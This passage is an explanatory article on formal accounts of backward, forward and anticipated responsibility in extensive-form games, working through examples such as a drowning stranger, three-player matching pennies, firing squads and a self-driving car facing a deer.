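# Backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility in planning agents

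## What is the difference between being responsible for an outcome and taking on responsibility by choosing a plan?

Responsibility is a relation between an agent and an outcome. Philosophers call it backward-looking when the outcome has already happened, as when a driver is responsible for a crash, and forward-looking when the outcome is in the future, as when a parent is responsible for a child's safety. Researchers in game theory and formal ethics try to define both exactly, usually with diagrams that show who chooses when, what each person knows then, and where chance plays a role. The definitions get difficult when an agent chooses a plan, because she has settled what she will do but nothing has happened yet that anyone could blame her for.

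A passer-by sees a stranger drowning. If she goes in at once, the stranger lives. If she hesitates, there is a 0.3 probability that the stranger dies before she can act. Otherwise, she can still help or walk on and let the stranger drown. Heitzig and Hiller (2020) describe this case in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, without fixing the probability. Their example of a reason to hesitate is wanting to finish an ice cream first. They acknowledge that this would be odd behaviour, but use the case because delay in cutting greenhouse gas emissions has the same structure.

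Before she chooses, nobody has died and she has done nothing wrong. But the stranger's life depends on her, and most people would say she ought to go in. Suppose she chooses "hesitate, then help". The stranger is still alive and will probably survive, so she has no death to answer for. But she can work out that the stranger will die with probability 0.3, and that she could have prevented that death.

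If she went in at once, she is not to blame for anything. If she hesitated and it was too late, someone died whom she could have saved, even though she meant to help. If she got a second chance and walked on, she failed twice, which Heitzig and Hiller think may deserve a harsher verdict than failing once. If she hesitated but was lucky enough to get a second chance and pulled the stranger out, some accounts hold that she bears no responsibility, since nobody died. Heitzig and Hiller answer that she still gambled with a life. Philosophers discuss such cases as examples of moral luck. People judge one another partly by things that none of them controlled, and it is hard to say whether they should.

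### Backward, forward and anticipated responsibility

Everyday speech uses the same word for both kinds of responsibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question "What is a person responsible for?" can be about who was at fault or about someone's duties. Heitzig and Hiller found both uses in a single sentence by the American politician Mike Huckabee, who left it to scientists to decide whether humans are responsible for climate change and then called it everybody's responsibility to leave the planet in better shape.

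An observer assigns backward responsibility after the final outcome, based on the choices that led to it. An agent or group has forward responsibility before the outcome is settled. Heitzig and Hiller connect backward responsibility with accountability and blame, and forward responsibility with obligation and duty. Their earlier slides, *Measures of individual and groupwise ex-post and ex-ante responsibility in extensive-form games* (2019), give rough, symmetrical working definitions. An agent has more backward responsibility for a bad outcome the more it could have done to prevent it, and more forward responsibility to help prevent one the more influence it can still exert.

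Anticipated responsibility is the backward responsibility that an agent, when choosing a strategy, foresees it may come to bear. The textbook chapter *Role-responsibility* (2013) describes an everyday version, in which a person whom others have held responsible for past acts knows that they may do so again, and so perhaps thinks things through a little more carefully. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023) define an agent as anticipating responsibility for an outcome under a plan if the agent would bear backward responsibility for that outcome in at least one possible combination of starting situation and other agents' actions. In *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), too, anticipation means the responsibility that an agent could incur by a choice. Parker and colleagues also considered a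 stricter version, which requires that the agent would bear responsibility in every possible case, but found little use for it.

The passer-by has forward responsibility whatever she is planning, because the stranger's life depends on her either way. The responsibility she anticipates, however, depends on her plan. She could later be held responsible if she plans to hesitate before helping, but not if she plans to go in at once. Anticipated responsibility is not yet backward responsibility, because the outcome she fears may never happen. One weakness of the definition by Parker and colleagues is that their model contains no probabilities, so it treats a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster the same as one with a chance of 0.3. They concede that "reasonably likely" would be a more intuitive test than "possible".

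In a 2011 account, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel holds that a person has forward-looking responsibility for something when she owes it to someone to see that it comes about. She has backward-looking responsibility when others may fittingly hold her responsible. He divides this backward-looking sense into accountability and blameworthiness. An accountable person has to explain herself, and she is also blameworthy only if she has no reasonable excuse. The classic excuses, which go back to Aristotle, are ignorance and compulsion. A passer-by who took the stranger's waving for play may well have to explain why she stood there, and her explanation may clear her of blame.

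According to van de Poel, a person can become accountable either by failing to discharge a forward-looking responsibility or by breaching some duty and thereby causing harm. Both require that she was able to act responsibly, had some causal connection to the outcome, and did something wrong, but what satisfies these conditions differs between the two cases. If the passer-by is the lifeguard on duty, she has a responsibility to the swimmers to see to it that nobody drowns. If someone drowns and she did not do her job, that is enough reason to hold her accountable, even if her causal link to the death is weak. If she is an ordinary visitor with a general duty to help promptly, her critics have to show that her breach of this duty caused the death. So a person can be accountable for an outcome that she never had a forward-looking responsibility to prevent.

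Formal models keep only part of this, so "responsible" in a theorem does not mean "blameworthy". Baier, Funke and Majumdar, in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021), cite van de Poel for their forward and backward notions but leave out values, intentions and the morality of the acts. Parker and colleagues decline to formalise moral responsibility because philosophers disagree about its criteria. Heitzig and Hiller go further and try to state how one *should* ascribe responsibility. Even in their work, most of the moral judgement comes before the calculation, when somebody decides which outcomes are bad and what the agents could reasonably have known.

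### The game tree

A game tree, which game theorists also call an extensive-form game, is a diagram that begins at a single point and branches until it reaches the possible endings. The version by Heitzig and Hiller has four kinds of branching points and endings, or nodes:

- At a decision node, an agent picks one of its available actions, and doing nothing counts as an action.
- At a chance node, one of several things happens, with known probabilities.
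- At an ambiguity node, one of several things happens, and nobody can justify any probabilities for them.
- At an outcome node, the story is over.

Ordinary games also give every player a payoff at each outcome. Heitzig and Hiller replace the payoffs with a set of ethically undesired outcomes, called the undesired event and written ε. The passer-by's tree has a decision node (go in or hesitate), then a chance node with branches of 0.3 and 0.7, then a second decision node on the luckier branch (help or walk on). Of the four outcomes, ε contains the two in which someone dies, either because it was too late or because the passer-by walked on. Baier and colleagues use nearly the same kind of tree, but without ambiguity nodes. They mark each outcome according to whether the event occurred, and a player called Nature makes the random moves.

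An agent does not always know where in the tree it is. In another of Heitzig and Hiller's examples, someone decides whether to shoot at a prisoner without knowing whether the gun is loaded. The tree has one decision node where the shooter's gun is loaded and another where it is empty. Together they form an information set, a group of decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart when it chooses, so the shooter has to take the same action at both. Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. If two people throw stones at a window and neither sees the other, a modeller can draw one throw before the other and put the later thrower's nodes into one information set.

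Modellers can also account for van de Poel's excuse of ignorance here. Heitzig and Hiller tell those who regard some kinds of ignorance as a moral excuse to draw the information sets accordingly. They add that the actions in the tree can be those the agent reasonably believes it has. So two modellers who agree on every formula can still disagree about a case if one thinks the shooter should have checked the gun and the other does not.

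A strategy is a full plan that fixes what the agent does at every decision point it may reach, with the same action throughout an information set. It can leave out points that its own earlier choices rule out. The passer-by therefore has three strategies:

| Strategy | What can happen | Probability of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Go in at once | The stranger lives | 0 |
| Hesitate, then help | Death with probability 0.3, rescue with 0.7 | 0.3 |
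| Hesitate, then walk on | The stranger dies either way | 1 |

A scenario, the counterpart of a strategy, is one complete way in which the ambiguity and everyone else's choices could turn out. Once a strategy σ and a scenario ζ are fixed, only chance remains, so every outcome has a definite probability. Adding up the probabilities of the outcomes in ε gives the likelihood of the undesired event from a node v onwards, which Heitzig and Hiller write as ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ).

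The only uncertainty in the original story is chance, so there is just one trivial scenario and each strategy has one likelihood. In a variant, the passer-by knows that the current is either weak, in which case hesitating is fatal with probability 0.1, or strong, in which case it is fatal with probability 0.6, but she has no grounds for assigning odds to the two. The tree now starts with an ambiguity node, and her first decision nodes in the two branches form one information set because she cannot tell the currents apart. "Hesitate, then help" has a likelihood of 0.1 in one scenario and 0.6 in the other, and she has no justified way to combine them into a single number. Heitzig and Hiller had this sort of case in mind. Climate scientists often report ranges of probabilities, and an ambiguity node followed by chance nodes can represent such a range. The numerical measures of responsibility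 differ largely in how they treat a range of likelihoods.

The same definitions apply to groups. Heitzig and Hiller count any nonempty set of agents as a group, even if its members have never met and cannot communicate. A group's strategy covers all its members' decisions, and its scenarios cover the decisions of everyone outside it.

### Risk and ambiguity

Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, and ambiguity is uncertainty in which the possibilities are known but no probabilities can be justified. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty. Many decision theorists thought it pointless, because Frank Ramsey and later Leonard Savage had argued that a person's bets reveal her degrees of belief. If her choices obey a few plausible rules, she acts as if she had a probability for everything, so all her uncertainty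 counts as risk.

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg responded in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with an example about an urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. One ball is drawn at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or if it is black? What if the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow"? Ellsberg reports that people very often choose red in the first question and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both answers. Preferring red to black would mean P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" would mean P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red). People seem to prefer bets with known odds. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is 2/3, but the odds of the other two bets are unknown.

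Ellsberg collected these answers informally, not in a controlled experiment, but he pointed to a similar experiment by John Chipman with similar results. Some of the respected theorists he asked, including Paul Samuelson, followed the rules. Others broke them and, after thinking it over, still wanted to break them. Savage himself was in this second group when Ellsberg last asked him.

Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of one's information that comes in degrees and depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and unanimity. The obituary *Daniel Ellsberg has died* notes that the word has since come to mean simply that there are no well-defined probabilities, which is the sense meant in "ambiguity node". Ellsberg's urn example shows that sensible people do not always act on probabilities, but a firm follower of Savage can answer that they ought to. Heitzig and Hiller need a somewhat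 different claim, that an agent cannot always *justify* a probability to someone who is judging the agent.

Heitzig and Hiller apply this claim most boldly to other people's choices. In their 2019 slides, a soldier in a firing squad reasons that each of the others will shoot with probability p, so the target will almost surely die anyway. With N soldiers, his own shot makes a difference only if none of the others shoots, which has probability (1 − p)^(N − 1). For ten soldiers and p = 0.5, that is about 0.002, so he seems to bear almost no responsibility. Heitzig and Hiller reject this calculation because the others choose freely, so the soldier cannot rightfully claim to know p, and the tree should treat their shots as ambiguity.

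Treating other people's choices as always ambiguous seems right for the firing squad, but it is harder to accept as a general rule. A driver who goes through a green light relies on the cross traffic to stop, and that belief looks about as reasonable as most beliefs about the weather. Under the rule, the driver must still consider a scenario in which everybody runs the red light. The rule removes a convenient excuse, but it also treats careful reliance on other people the same as wishful thinking.

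### The same words for different things

Authors in this field do not agree on what "forward" and "backward" mean, and the difference can change a result completely.

Baier and colleagues define forward responsibility as a group's power to make sure that an event never happens, when no smaller part of the group could do so alone. They ascribe it for the game as a whole. Heitzig and Hiller ascribe it at a particular decision node, and roughly mean how much is at stake in the choice there. The passer-by would have some when she first sees the stranger and again at her second chance, if she gets that far. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use "forward reasoning" for planning with anticipated responsibility, in which agents choose strategies by weighing their expected rewards against the responsibility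 they may incur. Parker and colleagues study much the same kind of planning but say that they treat only backward-looking responsibility, because they reserve "forward-looking" for obligations.

An agent can hardly have a duty to prevent a death it cannot prevent, but many people could prevent some harm and have no duty to do so. A proof that a group is forward responsible in the sense of Baier and colleagues therefore shows that the group could have kept everyone safe, but not that it was obliged to.

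Researchers also use "backward" in different ways. Baier and colleagues assign backward responsibility for one particular course of play, and only if it ended in the undesired event, so their definition doesn't apply to the passer-by who hesitated if the stranger survived anyway. Heitzig and Hiller define theirs for every outcome, good or bad, and in the 2019 slides they call it "counterfactual" responsibility when the harm did not occur. Mu and Najib also call their quantity backward, or retrospective, but they compute it from the strategies that the agents follow. In their example of two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction, the calculation uses only each vehicle's probability of braking and the state of the road, so it doesn't require a crash to have happened. Applied to the passer-by, this kind of measure would describe the plan "hesitate, then help", and it would be the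 same whether the stranger lived or died.

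## Who can prevent an outcome, and who could have prevented it?

Some definitions of responsibility are binary. Under these definitions, a group of agents either can or cannot prevent the undesired event for certain, and once the event has happened, the group either could or could not have prevented it. Baier and colleagues define three such notions for groups and then divide the responsibility among the members. They call one complete path through the game tree a play, and a play that ends in ε a bad play.

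- A group is forward responsible for ε, as before, if it has a joint strategy that is certain to avoid ε.
- It is strategically backward responsible after a bad play if, at some point along that play, it still had a joint strategy that would have avoided ε for certain, given what its members knew at the time.
- It is causally backward responsible after a bad play if a different joint strategy would have avoided ε, assuming that the other agents kept to their strategies and the chance events of that play stayed the same.

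In all three cases, a group is responsible only if no smaller group within it passes the same test. Without this condition, a lifeguard's grandmother would share responsibility for drownings that the lifeguard can prevent alone, because the two of them together can also prevent them.

"Given what its members knew" means that the strategy has to work from every decision point in the information set, not just from the one the group had reached. Causal responsibility drops this requirement and treats the group as if it had guessed everyone else's plans correctly. This makes it the same as the "but for" test in law, which asks whether the event would have happened but for what the group did. A strategically responsible group always contains a causally responsible one, since a strategy that works against anything the others might do also works against what they did.

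### Matching pennies with three players

Baier and colleagues use a small game as their running example, in which ε means that two coins show different sides. Player 1 chooses mode A or mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each pick heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, chance tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before picking a side.

No single player can rule out a mismatch. Player 3 comes closest but has to guess if player 1 chooses mode A. Players 1 and 3 can rule it out together if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the toss. Players 2 and 3 can also do so if they agree on heads for mode A and player 3 copies the toss in mode B. Players 1 and 2 cannot, because player 3 can cause a mismatch in either mode. The two forward responsible groups are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

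To get individual shares, Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Let g(C) be 1 if the set of players C contains a responsible group and 0 if it does not. The players enter a room one by one, and a player's share is the average, over all possible orders, of how much g rises when she walks in. Here there are six orders. Player 3's arrival makes the difference in four of them, player 1's only in the order 3, 1, 2, and player 2's only in the order 3, 2, 1. The forward shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The same calculation works for the backward notions:

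| Kind of responsibility | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Strategic, after a mismatch in mode B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal, after a mismatch in mode A, if player 3 would have copied the toss in mode B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Causal, after a mismatch in mode B, if players 2 and 3 would have matched in mode A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

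In mode B, player 3 saw the coin and picked the other side, so strategic responsibility falls on that player alone. The causal shares depend on what players would have done in a mode they never played. Player 1 bears half in the last row only because players 2 and 3 would have matched in that mode. An observer can look this up if the players are computer programs, but has to rely on what they say if they are people.

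### Why one plan can cover every bad play

The main theorem of Baier and colleagues concerns games of perfect recall, in which no player forgets what she has seen or done. In these games, a group is forward responsible for ε exactly when, for every bad play, it contains a group that is strategically backward responsible, and no smaller part of it has this property.

One direction is easy, because a group with a strategy that avoids ε from the start has that strategy at the start of every bad play. The other direction is more surprising, because being able to prevent each bad play separately does not obviously give the group one strategy that prevents them all. The proof marks the first information set on each bad play at which the group could still have guaranteed avoiding ε. No path runs through two marked sets. If one did, a group with perfect recall would remember at the later set that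 it had passed the earlier one. Every play through the later set would then have passed the earlier one too, so the later set would not have been the first on any of them. The instructions for different marked sets therefore never conflict, and the group can combine them into one strategy. This strategy blocks every bad play, since each runs through a marked set.

The proof fails if the agent can forget. Suppose a guard sees a red or a green light and an hour later has to press the button of the same colour, but has forgotten which light he saw. If he fails, he nevertheless had a strategy that would have worked, such as "press red", when he saw the light. But he has no single strategy that works for both lights, because at the buttons he cannot tell the two situations apart.

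Suppose the guard were two people, one who sees the light and one who presses the button. Neither forgets anything, but the theorem would fail for the pair in the same way if they could not share what they know. Baier and colleagues give a counterexample with this structure. They avoid the problem by refining the group's information sets, so that its members pool everything they have seen and done. This generous assumption suits a ship's crew better than a crowd of strangers, who may count as able to prevent something only because the model includes this pooling.

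Checking whether a given group is responsible, in any of the three senses, takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the tree. Baier and colleagues prove this by turning the question into a game between the group and everyone else, which the group wins if ε does not happen. The group passes if it can win with probability 1, and fast algorithms for such games already exist. Deciding whether an individual has any share of the responsibility is harder. This problem is in NP, because a suitable group is easy to check once found, but there may be very many groups to search. Computing the exact share is in #P, the corresponding class of counting problems. The trees also grow quickly, since twenty people who each vote yes or no produce more than a million endings.

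### Four bystanders and ten marksmen

Three people lie injured after a car accident, and each will die without first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The undesired event is that at least one victim dies. Any three bystanders can prevent it, so each has a forward share of 1/4.

Suppose the first and third bystanders help and the other two do not. Baier and colleagues mistakenly conclude that the fourth alone is strategically responsible, with a share of 1, because one more helper would have saved everyone when she arrived. By their own definition, the second and third are also a responsible group. When the second arrived, one victim already had help, and she and the third could have saved the other two victims. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the fourth bystander and 1/6 each for the second and third. The theorem also implies that the fourth cannot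 be the only one responsible, because the first three are forward responsible together and so must contain a strategically responsible group after every bad play.

With the corrected numbers, the third bystander bears 1/6 of the responsibility even though she helped, because the test depends on what a group could have done, not on which members failed to do it. Her causal responsibility is zero. If all four bystanders would have acted as they did regardless of the others, either the second or the fourth could have saved the last victim, so those two bear half each and the two helpers bear none.

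The causal notion can also account for influence. In another version, only the first bystander helps, but the fourth would have helped if the third had. The third then bears 2/3 of the responsibility, and the second and fourth bear 1/6 each. Without this influence, the three would bear 1/3 each.

Baier and colleagues imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen in which exactly one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. Only all ten together can ensure that the prisoner lives, so each has a forward share of 1/10. If the prisoner dies, each also has a strategic backward share of 1/10. But the marksman whose rifle was loaded bears all the causal responsibility, whatever the others did. He knew no more than they did and acted no differently, so anyone who wants to blame him more than the rest has to accept moral luck.

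### An earlier account and a poisoned canteen

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) defines forward and backward responsibility for groups and uses the Shapley value to divide a group's responsibility among its members. In this framework, an agent must act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart. But for a group to be backward responsible, its strategy needs only to have prevented the outcome from the situation the group was actually in, even if it would have failed from others the group considered possible.

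Baier and colleagues object to this with one of Yazdanpanah and colleagues' own examples. A traveller is about to cross a desert. One enemy can poison the water in his canteen, and a second enemy, who does not know whether the first has done so, can empty it. The second enemy empties it and the traveller dies of thirst. If the water was clean, the second enemy alone is responsible, because leaving the water alone would have saved the traveller. If it was poisoned, each enemy bears half the responsibility. Yet the second enemy did the same thing with the same information in both cases.

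Under the strategic definition of Baier and colleagues, each enemy bears half of the responsibility, whether the water was poisoned or clean. The second enemy could never be certain that leaving the canteen alone would save the traveller, so only the two enemies together meet the definition. This result is odd if the water was clean, because half of the responsibility then falls on someone who never touched the canteen. Baier and colleagues can reply that under their causal notion, only the second enemy is responsible in that case. Yazdanpanah and colleagues can reply that they judge as an outsider who knows everything that happened, and such an outsider has a reason to treat clean and poisoned water differently.

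In matching pennies, neither player sees the other's choice. If the diagram shows one choice before the other, however, Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition makes only the later player responsible for a mismatch. This further objection to the definition is fair only when one player really does move later. If the choices are simultaneous, their framework lets a modeller represent them as one joint move, and each player then bears half the responsibility.

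Baier and colleagues also count their fast algorithm as an advantage, because checking responsibility in the earlier framework is complete for a class of problems at least as hard as NP. But the earlier framework can describe in a few states what a game tree must list path by path, so the two results measure computation relative to different inputs.

### Who broke the bottle?

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Neither is responsible under the but-for test, because the bottle would still have broken if just one of them had held back. They could have saved it only by both holding back, so Baier and colleagues give each half of the responsibility.

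Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl identify Suzy's throw as the cause of the bottle breaking. They describe a situation with variables and equations, and call something an actual cause of an event if changing it would have prevented the event while certain other facts stayed as they were. One such fact is that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. No similar choice of facts makes Billy's throw a cause.

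Baier and colleagues reply that nobody decides that a stone will fail to hit, so its failure should not settle who is responsible. They compare Suzy and Billy to two assassins who fire at the same person without knowing of each other. Whose bullet arrives first depends on physics, but Baier and colleagues would hold both assassins responsible. The comparison is persuasive about how badly the assassins behaved, but it is less clear that both are responsible for the *death*, since many lawyers would call shooting someone who is already dead attempted murder.

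Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, distinguish causal contribution from the power to prevent an outcome. In their version of the story, Billy's throw is not a cause if the bottle has already shattered. On this view, Halpern and Pearl are right about what broke the bottle, and Baier and colleagues are right about who could have saved it. In another example, two killers each add half a lethal dose of poison to a drink, and a waiter serves it while a guard who could have stepped in does nothing. The waiter contributed causally but could not have prevented the attempted murder, because one of the killers would have served the drink if he had not. The guard could have prevented it but did not contribute causally, while the killers meet both conditions.

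Another of Baier and colleagues' examples is harder for Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, an old friend of the bodyguard, adds poison only because he has seen the antidote go in and wants his friend to look important. The coffee drinker was never in danger. But Halpern and Pearl's definition allows us to keep the poison and remove the antidote, in which case the drinker dies, so the antidote counts as an actual cause of survival. Under Baier and colleagues' causal notion of responsibility, neither man alone is responsible for the survival.

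Hana Chockler and Halpern defined a degree of responsibility based on actual causation. Roughly, it is 1 divided by the smallest number of changes, including the agent's own, that would have undone the event. Suppose a candidate loses a vote by 4 to 7. Two of the seven opponents would have had to switch for the candidate to win, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the candidate loses by 5 to 6, each of the six opponents has a degree of 1. The Shapley shares change little, from 1/7 to 1/6. (Baier and colleagues print 1/4 for the 4 to 7 vote, but seven equal shares that add up to 1 must be 1/7 each.) The degree shows how close each voter came to deciding the vote and can be compared between votes, while the shares only compare people within one vote. However, applying the idea behind the degree to three-player matching pennies gives all three players 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both responsible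 groups.

Chockler and Halpern also define blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given its beliefs. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain that the enemy who poisoned the canteen has a degree of responsibility of 0 if the traveller died of thirst, but his blame is 1 if he was sure the traveller would drink.

### Preventing an outcome and seeing to it

Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, looks at single agents in games where everyone can see all earlier moves. The paper's example is Barry Beach, who was convicted of murder in Montana and petitioned for clemency in 2014. A state board could either deny the petition, which ended the matter, or recommend clemency to the Governor, who could then grant or refuse it.

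In the strategic backward-looking sense, a single agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it occurred and the agent, at some point in the play, had a strategy that would have prevented it. If the Governor refuses, he is counterfactually responsible for leaving Beach in prison. If the board denies the petition, nobody is, because the board could not have ensured that Beach went free (the Governor might have refused) and the Governor never got to choose. The group version gives each of them half the responsibility in that case, which seems unfair to the Governor.

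Seeing-to-it responsibility fits this case better. An agent is responsible for seeing to an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and itself removed the last alternative. The board meets all three conditions when it denies the petition. The second condition rules out a doctor who leaves a dying patient untreated for six days and cures him on the seventh. His treatment settled the matter, but the patient might have died on any earlier day.

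Shi proves that neither of these notions can be defined from the other using "not" and "and". The proof that counterfactual responsibility is not definable from seeing to it uses a game in which one agent chooses which of two others will move, and the chosen agent then picks a good or a bad ending. Nobody can guarantee either kind of ending from the start, so nobody is ever responsible for seeing to anything. Any formula built from seeing-to-it responsibility alone can therefore pick out just four sets of endings: the bad ones, the good ones, all of them or none. But an agent who moves and picks the bad ending is counterfactually responsible for it, while the other two are not. That agent's counterfactual responsibility therefore holds at a single ending, which no such formula can pick out.

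For the other direction, Shi uses a long game in which two agents take turns to stop or continue. The outcome holds at every ending except the first and the last. Whether an agent saw to it depends on who stopped the game, even if the game stopped near the beginning. Each use of counterfactual responsibility in a formula can draw distinctions only one step further back from the end, so for any formula, some game is too long for it to capture who saw to the outcome.

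The order of moves affects how the two notions of responsibility relate. Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, found that when all agents move once, simultaneously, counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing to it, but not the reverse. In Shi's games with two agents, someone is always responsible under at least one of the two notions for an outcome that was not inevitable. With three or more agents, such an outcome may leave no one responsible under either notion. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines which group procedures leave these gaps.

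### When nobody can be certain

Forward, strategic and counterfactual responsibility all require a strategy that is certain to prevent the undesired event. The passer-by had one, because he or she could have saved the drowning stranger by going in at once, but often no such strategy exists. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, describe a health adviser whose patient has a 60% risk of dying without treatment. Three treatments would lower the risk to 55%, 30% or 10%. If the adviser picks the first and the patient dies, the adviser is not responsible under these definitions, since no treatment was certain to prevent the death. The causal notion does not make the adviser responsible either, because nobody can say whether the patient would have survived with a different treatment.

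Baier and colleagues accept that no individual or group is responsible when all the agents together cannot rule out the event. That is reasonable if the event was bound to happen, but this patient would probably have lived with the best treatment. Requiring only that agents could have ruled out the event can also be too harsh. In Gladyshev and colleagues' other example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident at its normal speed and could reduce that risk to zero by stopping at a parking lot. If it drives on normally and crashes, it counts as responsible because stopping would have prevented the crash.

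The Shapley shares do not depend on probabilities either. Suppose the ten marksmen know that the first of them has the live bullet with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.01. The first can reduce the prisoner's risk of death far more than any of the others by refusing to shoot, but his forward share is still 1/10. Distinguishing him from the others requires a graded measure, which counts how much a choice changes the probability of the death.

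## How much responsibility does a choice carry under risk and ambiguity?

By picking the treatment with a 55% risk of death over one with a 10% risk, the health adviser made the patient's death 45 percentage points more likely. A graded measure of responsibility can use this number even though no treatment was certain to work. The calculation is easy because the adviser knows all the risks. Under ambiguity there is no single probability to compare, and graded measures differ mainly in what they use instead.

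### Raising the probability of harm

Heitzig and Hiller take their basic idea from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne, who holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome only to the extent that her choice made it more probable. Vallentyne (2010), in *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, compares someone who punctures a tyre in excellent condition with someone who punctures one in very poor condition. Both make sure that the tyre goes flat, but the first is more responsible, because the worn tyre might well have gone flat anyway. And if it is bound to rain in a minute, opening an umbrella now doesn't change the probability of rain, so opening one doesn't make anybody responsible for the rain.

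Whether a choice made an outcome more probable depends on the baseline. Vallentyne uses the probability just before the choice, which already reflects how likely the agent was to choose each option. Suppose the passer-by had a 90% disposition to hesitate and then help, and a 10% disposition to go in at once. Before she chose, the drowning stranger's probability of dying was 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Hesitating raised it by 0.03, to 0.3. If the stranger then dies, Vallentyne divides the bad luck in the same proportion as the risk, so the passer-by is responsible for a tenth of the death. He accepts that people with a strong disposition to do something are less responsible for doing it, unless their own earlier choices gave them the disposition. Heitzig and Hiller instead use the best the agent could have achieved as the baseline. The passer-by could have reduced the probability to 0, so the whole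 0.3 counts against her, whatever her disposition.

The two accounts also differ in how they treat other people's choices. Vallentyne assumes that everyone's choices have objective probabilities, while Heitzig and Hiller treat the choices of others as ambiguity, as they did with the firing squad. Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, give two reasons for this. The first is that such probabilities are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to assess objectively. The second is moral: reasoning from these probabilities would provide excuses that the three do not want to permit. Heitzig and Hiller call using such excuses "dodging".

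Raising the probability of harm is different from causing harm. Someone who gambles with another person's life may get lucky and cause no harm. A drug that lowers the risk of death for patients in general may still kill one of them. Hiller and colleagues therefore treat causing harm and raising its probability as separate grounds for responsibility, and their measures cover only the second.

### A benchmark without degrees

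Heitzig and Hiller first define a benchmark based on strict causation. A group's backward responsibility at an outcome is 1 if, on the path to that outcome, one of its members took an action that made ε certain when it had not been before, and 0 otherwise. Any path contains at most one such action. The benchmark has no forward counterpart.

If the passer-by gets her second chance and walks on, she scores 1 because her action makes the death certain. If she hesitates and gets no second chance, she scores 0 because chance makes the death certain. The benchmark gives an even worse result in a lottery vote, where one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. If 99 of 100 people vote for a harmful option and it wins, the 99 score 0 as a group, because their votes left a 1% chance that it would lose. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that strict causation makes too few distinctions to be useful in practice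 when chance plays a large part.

The four graded variants share a method. For every action a at a decision node v, each variant measures how much a worsens the prospects, as a difference between two probabilities of ε. Backward responsibility at an outcome is the sum of these differences over all the group's choices on the path to it. In variants 1, 2 and 4, forward responsibility at v is the largest difference that any available action would cause. Variant 3 uses a separate function for forward responsibility. In the formulas below, c(v, a) is the node that action a leads to, and ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ) is, as before, the probability of ε from node v onwards under strategy σ and scenario ζ.

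### The deer on the road

Heitzig and Hiller compare their variants on a choice between an ambiguous course and a risky one, and Hiller and colleagues turn this into a story. A self-driving car approaches a deer. It can keep steady, in which case it crashes if the deer stays where it is and passes safely if the deer moves. Nobody can justify a probability for what the deer will do. Or the car can swerve, which ends in a crash with a known probability p, whatever the deer does. With p = 0.3, the probabilities of a crash are:

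| | The deer moves | The deer stays |
|---|---|---|
| Keep steady (ambiguous) | 0 | 1 |
| Swerve (risky) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under the strict-causation benchmark the car scores 0 in every case, since neither action makes a crash certain. The graded variants distinguish between the two actions but differ on which is worse.

### Variant 1: guaranteed likelihood

The guaranteed likelihood is the lowest probability of ε still attainable if everything outside chance goes well:

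γ(v) = min over σ and ζ of ℓ(ε | v, σ, ζ)

The group follows its best strategy, the ambiguity resolves in its favour, and everybody else cooperates. The probability of harm cannot be lower than this. An action counts against the group by the amount by which it raises this minimum:

Δγ(v, a) = γ(c(v, a)) − γ(v)

The difference Δγ is never negative, because any strategy still open after the choice was also open before it. Backward responsibility is the sum of Δγ over the group's choices on the path, and forward responsibility is the maximum of Δγ(v, a) over the available actions.

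Before the car chooses, the guaranteed likelihood of a crash is 0, because the car might keep steady and the deer might move. It stays at 0 if the car keeps steady but rises to 0.3 if the car swerves. The backward value is therefore 0 for keeping steady and 0.3 for swerving. The forward value is the larger of the two, 0.3.

Heitzig and Hiller admit that one variant of their account is in a sense too optimistic, because it lets agents ignore the harm an action might do as long as that harm is not guaranteed. Under this variant, a car that drives straight at a deer and hits it bears no responsibility, although swerving would probably have prevented the crash.

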